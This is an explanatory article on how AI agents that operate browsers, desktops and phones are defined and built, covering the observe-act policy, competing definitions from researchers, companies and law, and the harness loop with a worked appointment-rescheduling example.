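# What counts as an autonomous AI agent in browsers, desktops and phones

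## Agents, environments and actions: the basic terms

An AI agent is a software system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out. Since late 2024, technology companies have offered agents that use the same web pages, desktop windows and phone apps as people, though the terms used to describe agents are much older. Most of these products run on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

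Suppose someone wants a curry delivered at seven. A chatbot can recommend a restaurant and explain how to order, but the person has to place the order. A macro, which is a recording of clicks and keystrokes that a computer plays back, can place the order by opening the delivery app and tapping where the "reorder" and "confirm" buttons were when it was recorded. If a button has since moved, the macro may tap blank space or the wrong button. An agent starts from the instruction "order my usual curry for seven". It opens the app, reads the screen, chooses a tap based on what is there, and checks the result before choosing the next one. If the usual restaurant is closed, it can try another or ask the person what to do.

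Something close to this already works on phones. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier on Zomato, a food-delivery app. Gemini tapped and scrolled through the app's ordinary screens. The task took some back-and-forth, and Singh had to allow Gemini into each app through a pop-up. Gemini left the final payment step to the user.

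Researchers draw much the same line between chatbots and agents, based on whether software carries out the text a system produces. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, covers 87 agents that operate computers. It excludes chatbots that consult outside tools but only give a person advice to follow. It includes systems that also produce only text, in the form of program code, provided that other software runs the code to operate the interface.

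The line between macro and agent is less clear. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A macro's steps are set before it runs, whereas an agent works out its steps during the run. But Foster treats this difference as a matter of degree, with fixed procedures at one end and systems that devise open-ended plans at the other. A macro with a few rules such as "if the button is missing, scroll down" is already slightly closer to the agent end.

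### Observations, actions and the policy

The standard definition comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The chapter defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators (the parts that produce an effect). For software, sensory input can include keystrokes and file contents, and writing a file is an action. The definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 on receiving 2 + 2. The chapter acknowledges this, but describes the term as a tool for analysing systems and says that applying it to a calculator doesn't help anyone understand the calculator. Rival definitions add conditions that exclude the calculator, commonly that an agent must pursue a goal.

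The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it can observe or change. In the curry example, that means the phone, the delivery app and, indirectly, the restaurant's order queue. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sorts these systems' environments into computers, phones and browsers. The environment's *state* is its full condition at a given moment. An *observation* is the part of that state the agent receives, usually a picture of the screen but sometimes the code behind a web page or a text description of what is on display.

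An *action* is one thing the agent does to the environment. It is often a short command with details filled in. *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) gives the examples left_click(x,y), where x and y fix a point on the screen, and type(text). The *action space* is the set of all actions the agent can take at a given moment. It depends on both the system and what people have connected it to. A plain chatbot can only send words to its user, but the same model has a far larger action space if it can also tap a phone screen.

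A *goal* is the situation that the agent's actions should bring about. The user states it in a sentence, which leaves out details. For example, "My usual curry for seven" sets no price limit and doesn't cover what should happen if the kitchen has run out of rice.

That leaves the rule for choosing the next action, which researchers call the *policy*. It fits on one line:

aₜ ∼ π( · | i, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ )

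At step t, counted from zero, oₜ is the observation and aₜ is the action the agent takes in response. The user's instruction is i. The vertical bar means "given", and the terms to its right are the policy's inputs: the instruction and every observation and action so far. The policy, π, assigns a probability to each action the agent could take, and the dot stands for any of those actions. The sign ∼ means that aₜ is drawn from these probabilities, so the same history can lead to different actions.

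In the curry example, o₀ is the phone's home screen and a₀ is a tap on the delivery app. o₁ is the app's front page and a₁ is a tap on the search box. When the agent chooses a₂, its policy can use the instruction, three screens and two taps. The macro is a degenerate case of the same scheme, because its next action depends only on t.

Sager and colleagues use essentially this formula, as do Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Lost in Recovery*, a study of how agents undo their mistakes. Authors add terms as needed. For example, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) adds a tutorial to the right of the bar, next to the instruction, because the agents in that study could consult one.

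An agent may need a history of its task as well as the current screen. Sager and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys several items from an online shop and has to remember what it has already put in the cart. Almost 60 of the 87 agents in their survey used some form of history. Few designs can keep all of it, because screenshots are large and a language model can take in only so much at once. Some keep the past actions and discard the old screens, and one keeps all the actions and the last two screenshots. As a result, an agent that compared delivery fees ten screens ago may no longer have the figures.

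In principle, a policy could be a table with one row for every possible history. *Intelligent Agents* calculates that the table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. An agent therefore has to compute the right action when it needs one. In most current agents, a language model does this, and ordinary software around it runs the repeated cycle of observing and acting.

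### What the screen leaves out

The formula deliberately contains observations rather than states. A screenshot might show only the application in front, while the computer's state includes every running program. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists other hidden parts of the state, including application memory, files, databases and network conditions. Such an environment is *partially observable*, meaning that the agent has to act on a partial view of it. For example, the restaurant may have stopped taking orders a minute ago, but the menu on the phone will look the same.

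Hidden state also makes an agent's work harder to check. Bang and colleagues point out that a hidden configuration file can change while every pixel of the screenshot stays the same. They wanted to test whether an agent that had gone wrong could restore the computer to an earlier state, so comparing screenshots was not enough. After the attempted repair, they replayed the remaining steps of a run that had succeeded. They counted the repair as successful if the task still came out right and the screen matched. This test treats two states as the same when the same further actions lead to the same results, which is more useful than checking only whether they look alike.

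The environment can also change on its own. According to Sager and colleagues, most research agents take a screenshot only after each of their own actions, as if nothing changed in between. If an email arrives between screenshots, the agent doesn't see it until it takes the next one.

### Some terms from computing

A *language model* is a large neural network that takes in text, and now often images, and produces text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing. In its basic form, as Foster notes, it is stateless. It turns one input into one output and keeps nothing afterwards, so the software around it has to supply the history again at every step.

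An *operating system*, such as Windows, macOS or Android, is the software that runs a device's other programs and divides the memory, storage and screen among them. It also controls their access to things like the camera and the user's files. A *permission* is a right to see or do a particular thing, and the user, the operating system or a website may grant it. The pop-up that Singh had to accept for each app was a permission request.

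A *virtual machine* is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system and files, that runs inside a real one. The idea dates back to IBM's mainframes of the 1960s. If an agent wrecks a virtual machine, the owner can delete it and start a clean copy. A *sandbox* is any closed-off environment that limits what a program's actions can reach, and a virtual machine is a common way to build one. An agent in a sandbox can still act outside it through any connection left open, such as a logged-in email account that lets it send email to real people.

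### From the 1990s to 2026

Software agents first became popular in the mid-1990s. In July 1994 the computing magazine Communications of the ACM (1994) ran a set of articles on them, including one by Pattie Maes of MIT. She described "interface agents" that would use artificial intelligence to help a person with computer tasks and would learn by watching that person (the passage is in Elon University's collection of predictions). According to MIT News in 1995, Maes complained that people had to make roughly one click for every task, and she expected them to start delegating instead. Also in 1995, Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, drew the diagram of an agent and its environment that the field still uses.

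From the 1990s through the 2010s, businesses relied on scripting. They used tools for "robotic process automation" that replayed recorded sequences of clicks, much like the curry macro. Hu and colleagues, whose survey covers reinforcement learning, write that these tools did well on repetitive work but failed badly when a button moved or a text field was renamed. Between about 2015 and 2022, researchers tried reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward. Their agents learned to operate small artificial web pages but did poorly with unfamiliar layouts and complicated instructions.

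The same survey dates the current period from 2023, when models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V could read both a screenshot and a written request. With these models, developers no longer had to script each application separately. In late 2024, Anthropic made computer use available for its Claude models, which worked from screenshots alone, and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025.

By 2026 the same ability had reached browsers, desktops and phones, as Google's releases show. In June, *Gemini Wants To Take Over Your Android Phone* (Kashif, 2026) described the company's plan for Gemini to handle tasks across a phone's apps. Later that month, Google gave outside developers a model for building agents that work in browsers, mobile apps and desktops (Abdullahi, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation*). In November, it released a version that operates a Mac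 while its owner keeps working (Pandey, 2026, *Google Gemini can now control your Mac while you keep working*). The same month, the phone feature that Singh tried reached the previous year's Pixel 10 in the United States, India, Japan and Britain.

### Capability and autonomy

*Capability* is what a system can do, and *autonomy* is what it does without a person. The two often rise together in product announcements, but a system can have a lot of either one and little of the other, so neither is a reliable measure of the other.

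The macro has very little capability but a good deal of autonomy. It can place one order in one app, and only until someone redesigns the screen, yet it may run every Friday for a year with no one watching. Singh's Gemini was more capable but less autonomous. It found its way through several unfamiliar apps, then stopped at the checkout page for a person to review the order and pay. Pressing "pay" is presumably no harder than the earlier taps. Google chose to stop it there and could change that without improving the model.

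Foster separates capability from *authority*. An agent may be able to send an email, spend money or delete a database without its user having authorised it to do any of these for the current task. Authority also differs from autonomy, since a user might authorise a purchase and still insist on watching every step.

The textbook tradition gives "autonomy" another meaning, which can confuse readers of older texts. In *Intelligent Agents*, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own observations. The chapter's example is a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way home but still goes through the motions of plugging its nest with it. By that standard, the Friday-night macro has no autonomy, however long it runs unattended.

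## How an AI agent has been defined

In a 1999 textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (separate from Russell and Norvig's chapter of the same name), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge found a general consensus that autonomy was central to the idea of an agent, but little agreement beyond that. He offered a definition anyway, because he feared that "agent" would otherwise lose all meaning, as "user friendly" had.

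For *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected more than twenty definitions of "AI agent" from research papers and company websites. They found the term used for everything from a system that answers a single prompt to one that handles customer support over many steps. Most definitions combine a few conditions, such as sensing, acting, pursuing a goal, remembering, and working without a person's help.

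### Perceiving, acting and taking the initiative

Russell and Norvig's definition has the fewest conditions, requiring only that an agent perceive an environment and act on it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, showed that every program meets this definition if the environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. They wanted a narrower definition, partly because people who heard about their work kept replying that agents sounded just like computer programs.

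"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later. The agenda can come from a designer, so software can qualify. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change what it will read next month, and because it stops after each run until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects the text on the fly might qualify.

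A thermostat also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it senses the temperature and switches on the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. They accepted this as a risk of covering everything from bacteria to people. They also held that a system is an agent only in relation to some environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, software that works from screenshots is not an agent on a computer that blocks screen capture.

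Wooldridge and his colleague Nicholas Jennings had published a more demanding list in 1995, which Mitchell and colleagues reproduce. It has four properties:

- Autonomy is operating without people's direct intervention, with some control over one's own actions and internal state.
- Social ability is communicating with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity is responding in good time to changes in the environment.
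- Pro-activeness is taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

In the curry example, an agent would show reactivity by noticing that the restaurant had closed and pro-activeness by looking for another one. Bent (2025) notes in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that Wooldridge and Jennings called this a "weak notion of agency". Their stronger notion added human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation.

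The thermostat fails the 1995 list because it communicates with no one and takes no initiative. In 1999, though, Wooldridge required only that an agent act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives, and he moved the other three properties into a separate definition of an *intelligent* agent. Under the 1999 definition, the thermostat is an agent, and so is xbiff, a small program that watched for new email and changed an icon when some arrived.

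Wooldridge's chapter also explains why an intelligent agent is hard to build. Any ordinary procedure is goal-directed in a limited sense, because its author wrote it to achieve something. It works as long as its assumptions hold while it runs and the goal is still worth achieving. The Friday-night macro depends on the "confirm" button not having moved and on its owner still wanting dinner. An intelligent agent has to respond when such an assumption fails, but if it responds to every change, it will never finish anything. Wooldridge compared these two failures to managers who stick with a doomed project and managers who keep switching projects.

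### Acting on someone's behalf

In everyday use, "agent" can also mean someone who acts for another person with permission, as in "estate agent". Franklin and Graesser noted both meanings and chose to define an agent as something that acts. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses "agent-for" for the other meaning, in which a system serves a purpose that matters to somebody else.

OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" (quoted in Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*). This uses "agent" in the sense of someone who acts for another person, as an estate agent does. The definition covers the result and the relationship with the user, but leaves open how the system accomplishes the task. Read literally, it includes a macro that orders a curry every Friday while its owner does something else.

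### Workflows and agents

Anthropic defines agents by how they work, as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A *tool* here is a function that a model can call, such as a web search or a calendar lookup. Anthropic contrasts agents with *workflows*, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in code and the model only fills in some of them.

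Suppose a shop wants to answer refund requests automatically. In a workflow, the code passes each email to a model, which labels it "refund" or "other". If the label is "refund", the code looks up the order, has the model draft a reply and sends it. The steps always come in the same order. An agent could use the same model, but it gets the email along with a set of tools. The model might look up the order, check the courier's tracking page because the parcel seems to be missing, and email the customer to request a photograph. It also determines when the job is done.

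*Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, summarises Anthropic's advice to use workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable and consistent, and agents for work that needs flexibility.

Mitchell and colleagues divide the range between the two into levels, according to how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's answer. One level up is a "router", where the model chooses between two branches written by a programmer. At the next level, the model chooses a tool and the inputs to give it. In a "multi-step agent", the model also controls whether the program continues to another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

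Definitions that look much alike differ on which of these levels count as agents. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which the program's steps run. Taken literally, this includes the router, even if the model makes only one choice in the whole program. Anthropic's definition fits the multi-step agent better, because choosing once between two branches is hardly directing a process.

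In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. They add that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops, and they accept these as other kinds of agent. Under their definition, then, an agent can be built with a language model but doesn't have to be.

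*Workflow vs. Agent* points out that real products often mix the two designs. A shopping agent may let the model choose every click while ordinary code forces a stop at the payment page. The distinction between workflows and agents is easier to apply to each part of such a system than to the whole.

### Degrees of agency

Some researchers treat agency as a matter of degree rather than drawing a single line between agents and other systems. According to Bent, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) proposes four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent, including long-term planning and "directness of impact". For example, a system that sends an email has a more direct impact than one that drafts it for a person to send. A team at OpenAI made a similar proposal in the same year. Its four dimensions were the complexity of the goal, the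 complexity of the environment, adaptability and independent execution.

Bent's own proposal combines a minimum standard with degrees above it. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements. It must change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and it must keep some record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three can then differ in what Bent calls "agenticness", a word chosen to avoid the philosophical weight of "agency". It has five dimensions, each with a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level:

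- Environmental interaction is how well the system perceives and manipulates its surroundings. It runs from a factory arm that picks up known parts to a household robot that cooks.
- Goal-directed behaviour runs from adjusting one narrow objective, such as stock levels in a warehouse, to forming abstract aims and revising them.
- Temporal coherence is keeping track of what has happened over time. A smart home system that remembers recent settings is at the threshold, and a research system that can draw on failed experiments from months ago is advanced.
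- Learning and adaptation is improving with experience.
- Autonomy is working without constant guidance, including when something goes wrong.

Bent's examples show why five scores can be more informative than one. A robot vacuum cleaner and an AI personal assistant that books travel and makes calls both reach the intermediate level of autonomy. The vacuum cleaner runs for long periods by itself but has only one simple goal, while the assistant handles several goals but has to check important decisions with its user.

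Bent rules out old-fashioned expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed set of rules, partly because they can't learn. But learning is not one of the three minimum requirements, and Bent counts the vacuum cleaner as an agent while describing it as unable to improve with experience. The autonomy scale also depends a good deal on capability, since a system moves up it by handling errors more cleverly.

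In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent gathered ways to measure the five dimensions. One of their measures, the *loop rate*, detects an agent that is going round in circles:

loop rate = 1 − (number of different actions or states) / (total number of steps)

An agent that takes 20 steps, 15 of them distinct, has a loop rate of 0.25. Another measure, fault robustness, is an agent's success rate when tools time out or return errors divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. If success falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75.

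Numbers like these allow more precise comparisons between agents than the three verbal levels do. However, many of them measure how well a system works rather than how much of an agent it is. For instance, Lassiter and Bent list consistency under environmental interaction, but a working thermostat would also be extremely consistent.

### Agency as generated behaviour

In October 2026, Foster proposed treating agency as persistent, goal-directed computation in an open environment. An environment is *open* if nobody has given the system a complete model of it for the task, so the system must interpret what it finds. On the web, for example, a shopping agent may reach a checkout page that its developers have never seen and have to work out from the words on the page what each button does.

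Foster's working definition has four parts: a goal, a memory that persists across interactions, an interface to the environment, and a "policy generator". The policy generator most distinguishes this definition from the older ones, because it requires an agent to work out its steps during the run. The curry macro doesn't do this, and neither does the thermostat, whose policy people fixed in advance.

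Foster's test excludes some elaborate software, such as the operators in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. An operator compares the servers' actual state with the desired state and corrects any difference. It would pass Franklin and Graesser's test because it runs continuously and its corrections change what it observes next, but it fails Foster's because developers specified the corrections in advance.

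Planning software is harder to classify. NASA's Remote Agent produced its own plans for a spacecraft about 25 years ago, long before language models could run agents. Foster replies that engineers first gave such planners a formal description of the possible states and of what each action would do. Today's agents often have to find out as they work what a tool does or whether an action is reversible. This difference is real and describes web browsing well, but it is awkward as a test because it depends on what the designers supplied. Someone watching two systems complete the same task might not be able to tell which one had been given such a description.

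*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, requires an agent to have a language model that keeps state across interactions, makes multi-step plans and uses external tools. The agent must also be able to act "without per-step human approval". Requiring a language model excludes all traditional automation, including the rule-based systems that Reid and colleagues accept.

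### Legal wording

The European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" but not an agent. Article 3(1) describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content and decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that legislators deliberately omitted a definition of agents because they wanted wording that would survive changes in technology. They read "varying levels of autonomy" as covering everything from an agent that needs confirmation for every action to one that needs none.

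The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes "AI agent" as a colloquial term for different kinds of product, and states that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models are enough to cover them. A model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can help determine whether the Commission designates it as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

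The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records, without a person's review or action. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The Act does not require intelligence, planning or learning, so a macro that places an order would seem to qualify. A sophisticated browser agent may not qualify if it waits for its owner to approve the order, at least for that purchase, because a person has reviewed it.

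### Six cases

The table applies nine definitions to six systems. The thermostat is a simple one with a single fixed rule. The chatbot can only reply with text. The macro is the curry order from earlier, and the workflow is the shop's refund program. The browser agent chooses its own clicks but asks its user before each purchase. The always-on assistant watches a person's email and calendar, remembers past requests and acts without waiting for a new one. Franklin and Graesser judged the thermostat themselves, and Bent judged simple chatbots. Most of the other verdicts come from applying each definition's wording to the system, and "arguable" means the wording supports either answer.

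| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools | Recorded macro | Fixed workflow that calls a model | Browser agent that asks before each purchase | Always-on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | No | No | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
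| Anthropic | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bent | No | No | No | No | Depends on memory | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Depends on memory | Yes |
| Foster | No | No | No | No | Depends on memory | Yes |
| EU AI Act ("AI system") | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every definition includes the always-on assistant, but they differ on the ordinary thermostat. It senses the results of its own actions, which satisfies Franklin and Graesser's definition, but it never plans, and Bent's definition requires several planned steps. The term "thermostat" now also covers smart thermostats, which learn a household's habits and adjust the heating accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues describe these as proactive AI agents.

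The dispute over the chatbot is about what counts as an action. Russell and Norvig's definition accepts text on a screen as an effect on the environment, while Bent requires a more lasting one. A chatbot is also idle between messages, much like the payroll program between runs. The EU definition clearly includes the chatbot, because generating content is enough to make something an AI system.

The macro doesn't meet most of the definitions because it doesn't look at the screen. Even Russell and Norvig's definition covers it only if the command to start counts as perception. OpenAI's definition covers the macro because it doesn't require sensing. OpenAI presumably didn't mean to include macros, and a fuller definition could easily exclude them, but the short version would be a poor basis for a contract or a regulation.

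A workflow that reads emails, calls a capable model and sends replies with real effects may look exactly like an agent to a customer. Anthropic and Foster do not count it as an agent because a programmer chose its steps in advance.

The browser agent is the most useful case because it resembles products that people can buy. Two conditions are hard to apply to it, the first of which is independence. Wooldridge and Jennings require an agent to operate without people's direct intervention, but they don't specify for how long or at which steps. Li and colleagues more specifically require that an agent be able to act without approval for each step. The browser agent asks for approval before each purchase, but it still meets this condition because it can take dozens of steps between purchases. If its owner changed a setting so that it asked before every click, it would no longer be an autonomous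 agent under their definition, even with the same model and tools. Nannini and colleagues would still call it an agent, but a semi-autonomous one.

The other condition is memory. Bent, Foster, and Li and colleagues all require some state to persist between or across "interactions". Nearly every browser agent meets this condition if a single click counts as an interaction, because it keeps some history of its current task. But if an interaction is a whole conversation, an agent that starts each task afresh does not qualify. Foster refers to accumulated experience, which suggests the stricter reading. Yet it would be strange to say that a system capable of booking an entire holiday is not an agent because it keeps no record of the task afterwards.

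### The case for a line and the case for degrees

Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". A definition that clearly separates agents from other programs would prevent that, and some uses of the word seem to need one. For example, a legal duty either applies to a company or doesn't, and a court asked whether two programs formed a contract has to rule yes or no.

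Most buyers won't study a profile of five scores. They need to know from a product's label whether the software will act in their accounts or only talk about acting. Salesforce, a business software company, describes AI agents as systems that "understand and respond to customer inquiries without human intervention", which could also describe a chatbot with no tools. The confusion also affects people who already use agents. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

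The best argument against drawing a single line between agents and other software is that no one has found one that suits every purpose. Franklin and Graesser expected their own definition to fail in borderline cases because real-world concepts have fuzzy edges. Bent acknowledges that a strict definition could also shut out valuable research. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has pointed to a grey zone between a system that prompts a model once, which is clearly not an agent, and one that plans and uses tools over many steps, which clearly is. Companies could also design around a single line. If a law applied only to systems that act without approval for each step, a company could add a confirmation box to every step and let users click through without reading.

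EU law shows that a regulator can set firm rules without defining "agent". According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal duties depend on where it works, what outside actions it takes and whose rights it affects. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act whether a fixed workflow or an agent does the ranking. This seems sensible, because the harm to the applicant is the same either way, but it may miss risks specific to agents, such as a long chain of actions that no one reviews. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a policy group, which concluded that the technical standards under development would probably not fully address those risks. A narrower rule could cover unreviewed actions directly, and it would need to define "unreviewed action" more than "agent".

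Researchers who measure these systems have less need for a line between agents and other systems. Bent describes two papers on "agents" from the same conference, one on linking several language models to make medical decisions and the other on training systems to play games such as hide and seek. The shared label doesn't make their results comparable, but stating how far each system plans, remembers and works unaided would at least show readers what was tested. Other scales grade how involved the user is, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents for governance.

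Rating systems by degree can also mislead if the ratings are combined. The macro would score high for running unattended and close to zero for planning, while the browser agent that asks before each purchase would score the reverse. Their averages might be similar, although only the browser agent could order dinner elsewhere if the usual restaurant had closed.

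## The loop that lets a language model act

A language model produces text and can't click a button or open a file itself, so developers connect it to an ordinary program called a *harness*. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, reads an action from its reply, carries out the action and sends back the result. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use (beta)* calls this exchange the "agent loop" when it repeats without user input.

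### One turn of the loop

Google's instructions for developers describe a typical version of the loop. The harness first sends the model the user's request, a screenshot and the type of device it will operate. The model replies with a *function call*, which specifies an action and its details. In Google's example, the action is a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a note that the click should open a search box.

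Google's models give positions on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the screen size, so the harness has to convert them. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the position (450, 120) becomes x = 0.45 × 1,440 = 648 and y = 0.12 × 900 = 108. The harness clicks there, waits for the page to load and sends the model a new screenshot. If the click fails, the harness adds the error message, and the model can try something else.

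The model's reply needs a fixed format because the harness is ordinary code, which can't act on an instruction like "try the search box near the top" without the box's coordinates.

Written as simplified code, the whole loop looks like this:

```
history = []
observation = observe(environment)
for step in 1 to step_limit:
    reply = model(goal, history, observation)
    if reply contains no action:
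        return reply                  # normally a report to the user
    if the action is valid and permitted:
        result = carry_out(action)
    else:
        result = error_message
    history = shorten(history + observation + reply + result)
    observation = observe(environment)
    if money_spent > cost_limit:
        return "stopped: over budget"
return "stopped: out of steps"
```

The fourth line applies the policy π. The other lines are the harness, which resends the goal and the history on every turn because the model is stateless. The harness can also pause at the permission check to ask the user to approve an action.

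The loop ends when the model returns a reply with no action in it, which the harness treats as the end of the task, or when the run reaches its cost or step limit. Google's sample code allows only five turns, which is enough for a demonstration but not for most errands.

### Moving a dentist's appointment

Suppose a user types, "Move my dentist's appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, any time after two." The harness has the dentist's website open in a browser. The table lists what the model receives and returns at each turn.

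| Turn | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surgery's home page, with the user logged in | Click "My appointments" |
| 2 | One appointment, Tuesday at 10 am, with "Reschedule" and "Cancel" buttons | Click "Reschedule" |
| 3 | A pop-up over the page: "How was your last visit?" | Click the cross in its corner |
| 4 | A calendar with Tuesday highlighted | Click "Thursday" |
| 5 | Free times on Thursday: 9 am, 2.30 pm, 4 pm | Click "2.30 pm" |
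| 6 | "Move your appointment to Thursday at 2.30 pm?" | Click "Confirm" |
| 7 | "Sorry, this time is no longer available" | Click "Back" |
| 8 | Free times on Thursday: 9 am, 4 pm | Click "4 pm" |
| 9 | "Move your appointment to Thursday at 4 pm?" | Click "Confirm" |
| 10 | The home page, with no message | Click "My appointments" |
| 11 | One appointment, Thursday at 4 pm | None. The model writes: "Your appointment is now on Thursday at 4 pm." |

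The plan changed twice, although the loop has no separate part for re-planning. After the click on "Reschedule", a survey appeared instead of the expected calendar. The harness called the model as usual, and because the observation now included the survey, the best next action was to close it.

The lost slot is a harder case because the click on "Confirm" worked, and only the next screen could show that the booking had failed. On turn 8 the model also needed the original instruction, because nothing on the page ruled out 9 am.

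On turn 2 the model could have clicked "Cancel" and then booked a new appointment. That plan looks just as reasonable, and it would have worked if Thursday had been quiet. But once the 2.30 slot had gone, the user would have had no appointment until the agent found another one. A good policy therefore has to take some account of which actions the agent can undo.

The check on turns 10 and 11 takes one extra click. Without it, the model would have had to infer from a bare home page that the second "Confirm" had succeeded.

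### What the harness adds

Reid and colleagues reserve "harness" for the software that runs the loop, and call the additional tools and modules a "scaffold". Many other writers use "harness" for both. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. It credits a series of LangChain articles with popularising the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" in early 2026.

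Much of a harness's work is managing the history. Models process text and images in small units called *tokens*, and providers usually charge by the token. If each turn adds k tokens and the harness resends everything, n turns use this many input tokens in total:

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1) / 2

If each screenshot takes 1,500 tokens and every turn resends all the earlier ones, a task of 100 turns would use about 7.6 million tokens on images alone. The history may also exceed the model's *context*, the amount of material it can take in at once, long before the cost becomes unacceptable.

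*Qwen-CUA* (Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes a simple remedy, a harness that keeps at most 20 screenshots. When the twenty-first arrives, the harness replaces the oldest ten with a fixed piece of text, and it repeats this every ten turns. In the 100-turn example, this would reduce the image tokens to about 2.2 million. Removing ten at a time also leaves the start of the history unchanged for several turns, so the computer can reuse its earlier processing of that part.

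The model's reasoning and past actions stay in the history, so a price the model wrote down remains after the screenshot it came from is removed. Other harnesses replace the early turns with a summary written by a language model. The summary can also preserve details from screenshots, but only those that seemed important when it was written.

A harness can let the model keep information after a task ends by giving it actions for saving notes and searching them later. An agent might save "prefers afternoon appointments" after the dentist task and find it months later when booking an optician. Whether an agent has this kind of memory often depends on whether a developer has switched it on in the harness.

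Harnesses also differ in how many actions they accept per turn. With OpenAI's *Computer use* tool, the model can return an ordered list of actions, and the harness carries out all of them before it takes another screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* also allows several calls in one turn. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model writes short Python programs that move the mouse and type, and it is instructed to check the screen after each small group of actions.

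A batch saves time when the steps are predictable, such as filling in a name and a date of birth. The model shouldn't batch turns 4 and 5 of the dentist task, because it can't know which times are free until it has opened Thursday. Batching also makes turn counts misleading. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks, Qwen-CUA averaged 218.9 turns per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 83.5, but Qwen-CUA could take only one action per turn.

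Finally, a harness can pass work to other models. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small, cheap model take most of the steps. Another small program reads the model's recent reasoning and actions and estimates how likely it is to be stuck. If the estimate is high enough, a larger model takes over. This arrangement had similar success to using the large model throughout and cut costs by up to 74.6%.

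Delegation can also be expensive. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes giving one model the same request to build a game under two harnesses. As a single agent, it took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. With a fuller harness that divided the work among several agents, it took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working game. This is only one comparison, and the second attempt ran 18 times as long.

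### One model, different powers

A model can act only through the functions its harness provides. For example, Google lets developers remove "click" from the list of available actions or add a function that returns control to the user.

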